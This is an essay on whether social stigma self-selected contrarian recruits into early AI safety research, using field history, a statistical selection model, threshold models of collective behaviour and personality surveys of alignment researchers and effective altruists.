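# Self-selection of contrarian recruits into stigmatized fields: the case of early AI safety

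## The argument and the early field of AI safety

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The part relevant here concerns loss of control, the possibility that people will build systems more capable than themselves, give them the wrong goals and then be unable to stop them. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", and in 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. An organized field took much longer to appear. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For roughly the next two decades, most academics who encountered such work thought it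 eccentric or worse.

Critics and members of the AI safety field have remarked on how similar the people in it seem. One explanation is self-selection, meaning that a group differs from the surrounding population because of who chose to join. On this account, only unusual people were willing to enter a field their peers laughed at, so its members would have seemed alike regardless of what its leaders did or what habits the field later formed.

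Many of the early recruits and much of the money came from two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking that Yudkowsky began around 2006 on the blog Overcoming Bias and continued on the forum LessWrong. EA is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. It started with causes such as malaria nets and deworming and later made AI one of its top priorities. EA dominates AI safety but accounts for only a small part of global health work, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer. The magazine's own main funder has EA roots.

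### The argument in five steps

Laid out as premises, the self-selection argument runs like this:

1. Joining AI safety carried a stigma penalty: a person who joined could expect to lose reputation, career prospects or friends.
2. People differ in how much they mind such a penalty.
3. Those who joined were, on the whole, those who minded it least.
4. Not minding disapproval goes with other traits, such as a taste for unpopular opinions, a certain politics or a certain way of arguing.
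5. So the field was already uniform in those other traits before it had a culture of its own.

If the penalty was real and large, it is hard to deny that it put off the people who minded it most. The claim that indifference to disapproval comes with a set of other traits is more doubtful, and so is the word "uniform" in the conclusion.

People who swim in a cold lake every January all tolerate cold water, and on average they may be older or fitter than the rest of the town. That difference in the average is a shift. Homogeneity is a narrow spread around the average. A group can have either without the other, so the swimmers' shift doesn't imply that they vote the same way or read the same books.

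Selecting people for indifference to disapproval will easily shift the average of any correlated trait, but it will narrow the spread of that trait much less unless the correlation is very strong. People who don't mind disagreeing with the majority also usually don't mind disagreeing with each other, so a field full of them ought to be quarrelsome rather than uniform.

### Who makes the argument

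The argument usually appears in parts. The best-known part is in *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Kelsey Piper in *03*, Asterisk's AI issue. Piper insists that the fear of extinction from AI was never a fringe idea, and cites Turing, Good and Stephen Hawking. But the field of people trying to do something about it was fringe "until very recently", she writes, and she calls that fact "profoundly important" for understanding the work done today. She describes the early researchers as individuals with "idiosyncratic theories of change", and traces their ideas to futurist and transhumanist circles steeped in science fiction.

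Piper comes close to claiming that the penalty selected the people who entered the field, but she never says so, and her next section is headed "Everyone Disagrees". She estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people were working on the problem, many of them at cross-purposes. Some thought they faced near-certain death, while colleagues working beside them put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, also reports disagreement. Many respondents held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to such views was stronger than the interviewer had expected.

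*The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a 2022 LessWrong post, discusses why machine learning researchers so rarely talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One commenter found the arguments for AI risk fairly weak and thought that their wide acceptance in effective altruism discussions "mostly reflects self-selection", since people who are already convinced are keener to discuss the subject. This is selection on belief, and it would occur even if nobody had ever ridiculed the field. The five-step argument also requires selection on temperament. Some people in the field have suggested this, guessing that early believers differed from others less in intelligence than in having a natural immunity to peer pressure.

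### Contrarian, risk-tolerant or like-minded

People discussing the early recruits tend to conflate three descriptions. Contrarians are unusually willing to hold and voice views that most of their peers reject. Risk-tolerant people will accept a real chance of loss for a possible gain. People are ideologically alike if they share views on politics, ethics or how the world works.

Holding unpopular opinions and being willing to take risks are separate traits. A tenured professor can defend an outlandish theory for thirty years at almost no risk, and plenty of people who stake their savings on a restaurant hold no unpopular opinions. AI safety would also be an odd choice for people who enjoy risk, since the work consists largely of worrying about what could go wrong. Joining early doesn't prove that someone was brave, either. David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal,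 recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that he was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects when he discovered deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. Katja Grace, who later ran surveys of AI researchers, writes in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she first met people worried about AI while traveling soon after her undergraduate degree. Neither had much professional standing to lose, and that alone can fill a field with young people, whatever their temperament.

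Nearly everyone who works on AI safety thinks AI could be dangerous, just as nearly everyone in cancer research thinks cancer is worth curing. This agreement is expected given the work they chose. Ideological similarity needs explaining only when it extends to questions the work doesn't settle, such as politics or whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly.

The stigma could plausibly have affected the field's politics. Another commenter under the 2022 post, who had worked in the AI lab of one of the largest technology companies, said that raising AGI safety there, even over lunch, was a faux pas. Colleagues would find it distracting and rude, and would take it as a sign of low status and of being one of those "LessWrong people" who were presumably "anti-woke" too. If this is right, the penalty was heavier for people whose friends were on the left, and the field would have lost left-leaning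 recruits even if contrarian personality played no part. This is one person's impression of one workplace, but it fits an observation by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent a year working on safety at OpenAI. He wrote that people in AI alignment (the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend) are "often centrists or libertarians", while those in AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias, are almost all on the left.

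### Two decades of disapproval

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2005 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2010 | DeepMind starts up in London |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI |
| From about 2016 | OpenAI and DeepMind build safety teams |
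| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Leading researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction risk |

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the rationalists, took an interest in AI risk around 2007. In 2015 he recalled in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that people who raised the concern then were usually told to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. When Grace went to stay with members of the community in 2009, there seemed to be about twenty of them in the South Bay, near San Francisco, though many more commented on the blogs.

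Krueger gives a detailed account from inside machine learning. He arrived in Montreal as a master's student in 2013, when deep learning was itself a fringe topic and talk of AI takeover was, in his words, "way more fringe". When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said he thought it would eat the earth, and the whole table looked at him as if he were crazy. After *Superintelligence* appeared, one of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, blamed the reported concerns on people who "read too much science fiction". Bengio, a founder of deep learning, now campaigns for action on the danger. An argument on the group's mailing list drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, virtually everyone Krueger spoke to about the risk in the early years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

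Krueger wrote this more than ten years later, with a story of vindication to tell, so his general impressions deserve less trust than the count of emails. He is also the academic who told Transformer that until quite recently most of his peers dismissed the field as "very fringe", so the two remarks come from a single source. The penalty he describes is mostly ridicule, which is unpleasant but much less serious than a ruined career. His supervisor argued with him openly and at length, and Krueger went on to finish a doctorate and become a professor.

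Other witnesses do agree that the disapproval likened the field to a religion or cult. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were suspicious, as one would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, called preoccupation with superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid", an allusion to the poisoned drink of the Jonestown cult.

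Prominent researchers were dismissive in public too. Andrew Ng, who had built AI teams at Google and Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Ng's and Etzioni's statements date from the period, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Both men were disputing a claim about the future of their own field, which is narrower than expressing contempt for a group of people.

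AI researchers were never unanimous in opposing the argument. Alexander's 2015 post was mainly a list of eminent AI researchers who had voiced concern about superintelligence or expected it within decades, beginning with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern publicly were telling him privately that the issue needed to be taken very seriously. In 2016 Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. At least half of respondents therefore thought the danger was far from negligible, at a time when very few people worked on it. This supports the self-selection argument in one respect, because a stigma penalty would produce such a gap between private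 belief and public action.

A field could also end up with mostly contrarian recruits because other people see no way to make progress in it. Aaronson had known the rationalists since about 2006 and accepted that machines might one day surpass us, yet he kept the movement "at arm's length" because he could see no way to make progress on alignment. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, delivered in November 2022, he argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory so that researchers can find their mistakes, and that alignment had neither. He saw a risk of "cult-like dynamics", in which influential leaders decide what counts as important. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2023), Aaronson compared the early work to theology, and said he meant no insult by it. He accepted OpenAI's offer in 2022, partly because language models had given researchers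 something to experiment on.

Aaronson's case suggests a different filter. Perhaps people joined early because they could tolerate years of reasoning from first principles with no data to correct them, and their indifference to ridicule didn't matter. That would also have produced a field of people who resembled each other. The two filters are hard to separate because usable experiments and respectability arrived within a few years of each other.

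Some of the respectability was deliberate. The name "AI safety" dates from around 2015, and Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, sees its adoption as an effort to make worries about extinction look legitimate by grouping them with problems like self-driving cars that crash. Company teams gave people doing the work salaries and colleagues. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, helped start the one at OpenAI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sorts entrants into four waves and places one of the divisions at about this time. The larger change came after ChatGPT. In January 2023 the editors of Asterisk expected their main task to be persuading anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers" to take the problem seriously. By the time the issue came out that June, the editors reported that their mothers were scared,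 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had declared their concern, and the British prime minister had called AI an existential risk.

### Rival explanations and their remedies

Four other processes could have made the field look uniform, and none of them requires the early recruits to have had unusual temperaments.

- Network recruitment: people join through friends, colleagues or a shared forum, and so resemble those already there.
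- Exit selection: a varied group of people joins, and those who fit least well leave.
- Closure: members keep out or push out people who differ from them; Transformer, for one, calls the field walled off "intentionally".
- Conversion: newcomers arrive with different views and come to agree with their colleagues over time.

Several of these may have worked at once, but they call for different remedies. If outsiders stayed away because joining was embarrassing, the remedy is to make it less embarrassing and invite a wider range of people, which is roughly what Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* proposes. People who joined later should then be more varied than the founders, even if nobody changes how the field runs itself. If members kept outsiders out, invitations will do little, because new arrivals will meet the same barrier. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, an essay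 on the EA Forum, describes one such barrier, which is that newcomers are expected to accept the premises of *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's writing before anyone thinks the newcomers worth talking to. The remedy in that case is to change the reading list or drop the requirement. If dissenters leave after a year or two, the field has to find out why. If recruits come to adopt the field's prevailing views, it could double its intake without becoming any more varied.

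The answer also affects how much weight an outsider should give to agreement within the field. Agreement among a hundred researchers is strong evidence for a conclusion if they reached it separately, but their number adds very little if they joined because they already believed it. In that case, they are also likely to share blind spots.

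## How social disapproval filters who joins

A simple numerical model of the decision to join helps show how much a stigma penalty changes the make-up of a field, and in which traits, because this is hard to judge by intuition.

### A model of the decision to join

Suppose that people weigh two things against the stigma penalty, s. One is A, how convincing they find the cause. The other is T, their tolerance of disapproval. A person joins if

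A + T > s

Strong conviction can therefore offset sensitivity to ridicule, and tolerance of ridicule can offset weak conviction. Let A and T be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Independence means that how much people mind ridicule doesn't predict how convincing they find the cause. Both scales are measured from the average person, so s = 0 represents a field that the average person would be undecided about joining, not a field without stigma.

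If the penalty is 3, the cutoff is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, because the sum A + T has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of about 1.41. About 1.7% of people exceed it and therefore join. Their average sum can be calculated from the inverse Mills ratio, which is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it. The ratio here is 2.48, so the average joiner's sum is 2.48 × 1.41, or about 3.5. A and T contribute equally to that sum, so the average joiner has a T of about 1.75, a level of tolerance that only 4% of the population reaches.

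T equals half of the sum (T + A) plus half of the difference (T − A). The filter acts only on the sum, reducing its variance from 2 to about 0.21, while the variance of the difference stays at 2. Adding the two variances and dividing by four gives a variance of about 0.55 for T among joiners. Even an enormous penalty couldn't reduce this below 0.5, because the difference alone contributes that much.

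| Penalty (s) | Share who join | Mean T of joiners | Variance of T | Correlation of A and T among joiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.92 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 0.58 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.75 | 0.55 | −0.81 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 3 shrinks the field from half the population to about one person in sixty and triples its members' average tolerance. The variance of their tolerance falls only from 0.68 to 0.55. Most of the reduction in variance happens at the mildest penalty, and harsher penalties mainly raise the average.

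### The effect on other traits

The same model extends to traits that go with tolerance, such as politics or a way of arguing. If a third trait has a correlation of 0.3 with T, which is fairly strong by the standards of personality research, then at a penalty of 3 joiners average 0.53 standard deviations above the population mean on it. The trait's variance among joiners is 0.96, almost the same as in the general population.

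If a political question splits the public evenly, and people's leanings on it have a correlation of 0.3 with tolerance of disapproval, the joiners will split about 70 to 30. If one person in ten outside the field holds some odd opinion with the same correlation, between two and three in ten inside will hold it. A visitor would notice the difference and might report that everyone in the field holds the opinion, though more than three-quarters of the members don't.

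The filter alone can therefore give a field a recognizable lean on many questions at once, but not ideological uniformity.

### Why the thin-skinned joiners are the most convinced

A and T are independent in the population, but among joiners at a penalty of 3 their correlation is about −0.8. This is Berkson's paradox, named after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson, who in 1946 described how two unrelated conditions can seem connected among hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder, so a study of patients alone will find more gallbladder trouble among those without diabetes.

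The same thing happens to anyone who studies only the members of a stigmatized field. A person of average tolerance, with T at 0, needs an A above 3 to join, and only about one in 740 has it. Someone with T at 2 needs an A above 1, and one in six has it. Among those who join, the mean A is about 3.3 for people of average tolerance and 1.5 for those with T at 2. Members who mind disapproval must therefore have found the case overwhelming.

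Because stigma filters who joins, surveys of members alone are easy to misread. A researcher would find that the most contrarian members were the least convinced, and might conclude that a contrarian temperament makes people doubt the cause, though it has no such effect in the population. Harsh disapproval would also deter conventional people unless they were very devoted, yet the researcher might take the many devoted, rather conventional members as proof that stigma had not affected who joined.

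### When conviction cannot make up for a thin skin

Adding A and T assumes that enough of one can always make up for too little of the other, which isn't true for some penalties. If joining meant certain dismissal, a person with a family to support might stay out however good the arguments were. A and T would then each have to exceed a separate threshold.

About 2.3% of people pass a bar of 2 on T alone. Their mean T is 2.37 and its variance is only 0.11, so they are much alike in their tolerance of disapproval. The negative correlation between T and A also disappears, because conviction no longer helps anyone pass. But the third trait still has a variance of 0.92. This bar would halve another trait's variance only if that trait had a correlation of about 0.75 with T, which would make the two nearly the same trait.

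In early AI safety, social disapproval seems to have been something that enough interest in the subject could outweigh, rather than a separate bar to entry. David Krueger and others described mostly ridicule, which people put up with if they care enough about the subject. Some people, such as junior researchers whose supervisors would not have tolerated the topic, may have faced a barrier that interest could not outweigh.

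### Which assumptions carry the results

Economists have studied this kind of model since 1951, when A. D. Roy asked who becomes a hunter and who a fisherman if people choose the trade that pays them better. Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, explains why the average earnings of hunters and fishermen don't show what a fisherman would gain by switching trades. The people in each trade chose it partly because they were good at it. Comparing AI safety researchers with other computer scientists has the same problem, since it mixes the field's effects on its members with traits they had before they joined.

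Hotz then follows George Borjas's 1987 version, in which workers emigrate if their gain in earnings exceeds the cost of moving. One outcome is "refugee" sorting, which arises when the two countries reward sufficiently different skills. Migrants then come from the lower part of the earnings scale at home and land in the upper part abroad. Something like this could have happened in AI safety. If academic machine learning rewarded publications and engineering while the early safety field rewarded long philosophical essays, a self-taught writer such as Yudkowsky could gain a good deal by joining the field and give up little. Such selection by talent and opportunity would occur even if everyone minded ridicule equally.

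The numbers above also assume that A and T are independent. If people who tolerate disapproval are instead more easily convinced by unpopular causes, with a correlation of 0.5 between A and T, then 4.2% of people join at a penalty of 3. Their mean T rises slightly to 1.85, and its variance drops to 0.35, so the filter narrows the field noticeably more. Such a correlation is plausible, since people who enjoy unpopular opinions may well be more receptive to them.

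Luck weakens this effect, so the more it decides who joins, the more ordinary the members are. People enter fields because of a chance meeting or a free summer, as Katja Grace did when she came across the subject while traveling. Adding a third term to the sum for luck, as variable as the other two, gives joiners at a penalty of 3 a mean T of only 1.23, with a variance of 0.71.

The assumption of a bell curve also matters. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1990) shows that most of the main results of Roy's model hold if differences in skill are "log concave", a property of distributions whose tails thin out quickly, as the bell curve's do, but that few hold for distributions in general. There is no strong reason to think that tolerance of disapproval has a thin tail. If its tail is long, with most people minding ridicule about equally and a few hardly at all, a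 high bar on T can leave joiners more varied than the population.

Heckman and Honoré proved that if the only data are on earnings, Roy's model can fit any pattern unless one makes assumptions about how skills are distributed. Variation, for example in prices across several markets, makes the model testable. Similarly, a single snapshot of a stigmatized field's members can't establish that stigma selected them. A better test would be to watch the membership as the social penalty for joining changes, or to compare the field with others where the penalty is different.

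### When the penalty depends on who has already joined

The tenth person to join a ridiculed field faces a smaller social penalty than the first. Granovetter (1978) built a model around this fact in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the proportion of a group they would have to see join before joining themselves. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, migration and the adoption of new technologies.

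A person's threshold for rioting is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only the first person riots. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by one person.

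The jump can be just as abrupt when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter gave 100 people an average threshold of 25 and varied only the spread. The number of rioters rose gradually to about six as the standard deviation approached about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just past that point. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The self-selection argument relies on such an inference, because it takes a field's small size and the mockery it receives as evidence of its members' temperament.

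Under a threshold model, AI safety could stay tiny for years even though many people would gladly have joined a larger field. Granovetter thought such models were especially useful where average preferences favor an action that nobody takes. This may describe the researchers who privately gave human extinction a 5% chance in 2016 but worked on something else. The model also allows for sudden growth, such as that which followed ChatGPT, without any change in people's tolerance of disapproval.

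A person's threshold depends on circumstances as well as temperament. Teachers without tenure have more to lose by striking, so Granovetter expected them to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers. Two people can also have the same threshold for opposite reasons and hold quite different politics, which he described as "strange bedfellows". A field's first members could therefore all have had low thresholds but agreed on very little.

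Friends also influence whether a person joins. In one of Granovetter's calculations, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and an onlooker will join once participation reaches 50%. The onlooker knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. This raises the participation the onlooker perceives to 52.5%, so the onlooker joins, while someone with the same threshold but no friends in the crowd would not.

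Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed Granovetter's assumption that people always act exactly when their thresholds are met. In their simulations, each person had a small chance of acting too early or failing to act once the threshold was met. This made group outcomes more predictable, because an accidental early joiner could fill a gap in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the process. In large groups with nobody willing to act first (threshold 0), chance alone could produce the first person to act. The founders of a movement may therefore include people with ordinary temperaments who happened to act early.

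Who joins early can also change the penalty for those who join later. If the early members are brash or known for other strange opinions, people will assume newcomers are like them. The machine learning researcher whose colleagues associated AGI safety with "LessWrong people" described this kind of penalty. It is greatest for people who dislike the existing members, so a skew in membership that began by accident can reinforce itself. Granovetter's basic model omits this effect because people's decisions in it depend only on how many others have joined.

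### A filter made of arguments

Selection on belief can happen without ridicule, through the arguments themselves. The economist Philip Trammell described how in a blog post that Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on LessWrong as *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. In his account, people come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of philanthropic money or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it weak stop listening. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. How compelling each round seems to a listener is its true strength plus a random error.

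Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a case made in five rounds, and each round persuades 80% of those who hear it while the rest leave. About 410 people reach the last round and about 328 accept it. Whether or not the claim is true, four-fifths of those who hear the whole case believe it, even though about two-thirds of those who started were not convinced. In either case, believers can also correctly say of any skeptic that most people who heard the same round found the skeptic's objection unpersuasive.

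Trammell's filter selects on A, not T. It narrows a group far more effectively than the stigma penalty does, because people must accept the argument in each round, and enthusiasm for the first can't make up for rejecting the fourth. Everyone who remains accepts all five steps. If one of the steps is that AI progress will be sudden, the field will look united on that question, and neither contrarian temperament nor pressure from colleagues will have caused it.

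In the replies on LessWrong, Charlie Steiner pointed out that the strict sequence isn't essential, since the result would be much the same if people sampled all the arguments at different rates and eventually lost patience with the subject. Another user, Raemon, objected that the trouble with critics was the quality of their replies. After about four years of reading these replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, Raemon had come to think that they missed the main points, and took this as evidence that the arguments for AI risk were sound. But people who left after the first round would not have seen the points made in the fourth, so believers would find their replies beside the point whether or not the claim was true. Raemon's observation carries more weight against critics who had read everything, and Raemon acknowledged that some critics now engage with most of the real points.

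The post's comments also quote an unkind extension of the argument by a writer called 1a3orn, which is that a movement with a bad argument early on will face fewer objections later because the people most likely to object have already left. Advance-fee fraud works this way, since an implausible opening letter puts off skeptical people before the swindler wastes time on them. The effect doesn't require bad intentions, and an abrasive author whom critics can't bear to read can produce it just as a weak argument can.

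One survey shows how hard this filter is to detect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covered 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts knew the fewest such concepts. The survey's author infers that the field should explain its basic ideas better. But Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern, since people who find the opening arguments weak have no reason to learn the vocabulary. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to study the full case and see how many changed their minds.

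### Do contrarians agree with each other?

On whether contrarians share more than their contrariness, Yudkowsky wrote two essays in 2009 that seem to give opposite answers.

In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky recalled running an online fundraising appeal for a nonprofit he left unnamed, almost certainly the Singularity Institute. Almost at once, people began posting to the mailing lists to explain why they weren't giving. Some questioned the organization's mission, and others suggested different sources of funding. Meanwhile donations were arriving, including one for $111.11 with a cheerful note. No donor posted in support, so each saw only objections on the lists. Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which people prove their intelligence by disagreeing and feel uneasy about agreeing in public. One commenter on the essay gave a similar explanation, writing that agreeing with Yudkowsky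 made a person look sycophantic and weak-minded.

This is one organizer's memory of a frustrating appeal, but it comes from the right time and probably from the people in question. It is evidence against the idea that a field of nonconformists will end up conforming. It also suggests that such people can seem to disagree more in public than they do, because the ones who agree keep quiet.

*The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, from that December, starts from the opposite intuition. Yudkowsky thought that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, and he proposed a "c-factor", a general tendency to hold contrarian views. He allowed that someone with extreme left-wing views is unlikely to hold extreme right-wing ones as well, and that the willingness to believe something counterintuitive may differ from the willingness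 to believe something low in prestige. He said a statistical analysis would prove him wrong if it sorted contrarian ideas into separate groups with no correlation between them.

The two essays conflict less than they appear to, because people with similar backgrounds can still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky described the crowd that couldn't agree on a fundraising appeal as largely atheist, libertarian, fond of technology and science fiction, and able to program. Their backgrounds differed greatly from the public's, but their opinions on what to do varied widely. Kelsey Piper found roughly the same pattern in the AI safety field in 2023.

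The c-factor would also have to be strong to produce uniformity. If two unpopular opinions each have a correlation of 0.3 with tolerance of disapproval, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is only 0.09. Among people who join at a penalty of 3, it falls to about 0.05, because they differ less in the trait that links the two opinions. Both opinions are more common inside the field than outside, but knowing that a member holds one barely helps predict whether they hold the other.

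A tight cluster of opinions within a community would therefore suggest a cause other than temperament. In his second essay, Yudkowsky listed a few positions as marks of sound judgment, including atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. One commenter warned that publishing such a list would encourage "rationalist posers" to signal agreement with it. Opinions would then cluster because members had learned which ones to hold.

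Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't cite an experiment supporting the c-factor. He suggested polling ten thousand intellectuals on a long list of contrarian views to see which ones the same people tended to hold, and said he had never heard of anyone doing this.

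## What surveys show about the people who joined

If stigma selected the people who entered AI safety, they should tolerate disapproval much better than most people. The most direct attempt to study their traits is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. In early 2024 the company, a for-profit then new to alignment research, gave personality tests to about 125 alignment researchers and 250 active EAs.

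AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible person who filled in the form. Researchers were eligible if they held a grant for alignment work, and EAs if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports $3,720 in donations from the researchers' survey, enough for 93 people at $40 each, so about a quarter of the 125 respondents seem not to have met the criteria. AE Studio kept them in and reported that stricter criteria made no difference to its main results.

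The researchers worked at places such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped lead an organization. Most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years.

### Appetite for risk

AE Studio measured risk-taking with the General Risk Propensity Scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Fewer than 15% of people in either group scored 4 or more, the company's threshold for being strongly inclined to take risks. The scores formed a rough bell curve that leaned slightly toward caution.

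This goes against the usual picture of the early recruit as someone who staked a career on a strange idea. But AE Studio didn't report how the public scores on the same scale. Alignment researchers could be bolder than average if only 5% of the public score 4 or more, but they are probably more timid if 25% do.

The self-selection argument is about tolerance of disapproval, not of risk, so even firm evidence of caution would not refute it. AE Studio measured self-control, patience and several other traits, but not how much people mind what others think of them.

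At least some members care how others see their community, though the evidence here is only one person's memory. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled answering a questionnaire for alignment and strategy researchers in August 2020. The commenter gave honest probabilities but felt uneasy about making the community "seem a bit weird", even though the answers were probably anonymous.

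### Contrarian temperament

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five. The one most relevant to contrariness is agreeableness, which covers warmth and cooperation, so a habitual dissenter should score low on it. Alignment researchers averaged slightly below the public on agreeableness, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They scored significantly higher on the other four traits, with the largest gap in neuroticism (proneness to negative emotion), followed by openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness and extraversion.

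If ridicule kept out people who were sensitive to it, high neuroticism among those who joined is surprising, since anxious people tend to take ridicule harder. But the difference may not be real. AE Studio appears to have taken its general-population figures from a study of Brazilians, so the gaps could partly reflect nationality, age or sex.

The results of the 2018 EA Survey suggest the opposite. About 1,500 people completed a ten-item Big Five test, and the analysts compared them with people of the same age and sex in the general public. Men in the movement were less neurotic than other men, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 40. The 2018 respondents were also less agreeable and less extraverted than the EAs AE Studio surveyed.

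AE Studio suggested that the movement might have changed in the six years between the surveys, or that its own respondents were more committed. Greater commitment doesn't fit the neuroticism results, because the 2018 respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week were, if anything, less neurotic than the rest. The two surveys also used different tests, which may matter more.

The choice of personality test probably affects the results for agreeableness. In the 2018 test, people said whether they were "sympathetic, warm" and, separately, whether they were "critical, quarrelsome". EAs scored fairly high on warmth, but many also said they were quarrelsome. AE Studio's test had no item like the second, so it could easily have missed the trait that matters most to the self-selection argument.

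Comparing AE Studio's two groups with each other gives better evidence of contrariness, since they took the same test at the same time. Alignment researchers were significantly less agreeable than EAs (t = 3.07), which, for groups of this size, is a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Alignment was the odder career of the two, so a stigma filter would produce this gap. But women usually score higher on agreeableness, and they made up about a third of the EAs and only about a tenth of the alignment researchers, so the sex ratio probably explains part of it.

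Within EA, the 2018 data show very little difference in personality between people who favored long-term causes such as AI and people who favored causes such as global poverty. Supporters of long-term causes scored slightly lower on perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. Having less of this habit could conceivably make disapproval easier to ignore. But favoring AI in a survey requires no sacrifice, so these results are weak evidence about who would have taken a job in the field.

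### Politics, values and gender

About 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people said they were conservative. About 80% of the EAs were progressive, and two were conservative. The EA figures look reliable because *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, found that 76.6% were on the left and 2.9% were on the right. Over 40% of the alignment researchers were neither progressive nor conservative, which fits Scott Aaronson's impression that many of them are centrists or libertarians.

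The near-absence of conservatives is the most striking uniformity in the survey, but stigma is unlikely to have caused it. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 26% of Americans in a large 2024 survey identified as Republicans. At a penalty of 3, the filter modeled earlier would shrink a group of that size to 3% only if progressive politics had a correlation of about 0.6 with tolerance of disapproval, twice the fairly strong link assumed there. A simpler explanation is that the field recruited from places with few conservatives. Only 10% of the readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, identified as Republicans in 2025, while 65% identified as Democrats.

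AE Studio also scored both groups on three moral values. Both placed little value on tradition and a lot on compassion. On average, alignment researchers favored liberty, meaning freedom from government control and the right to personal wealth, more than EAs did, though AI safety work doesn't require a particular view on it. Liberty scores in both groups were spread out in a rough bell curve.

Temperament and values were somewhat related to opinions about the field. A statistical model trained on the researchers' scores predicted their views on alignment better than chance, and the score for liberty was the most useful predictor of whether someone supported a pause in AI development. The links may be weak, though. AE Studio reported a correlation of 0.19 between impatience for rewards and enthusiasm for theoretical research, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in that enthusiasm.

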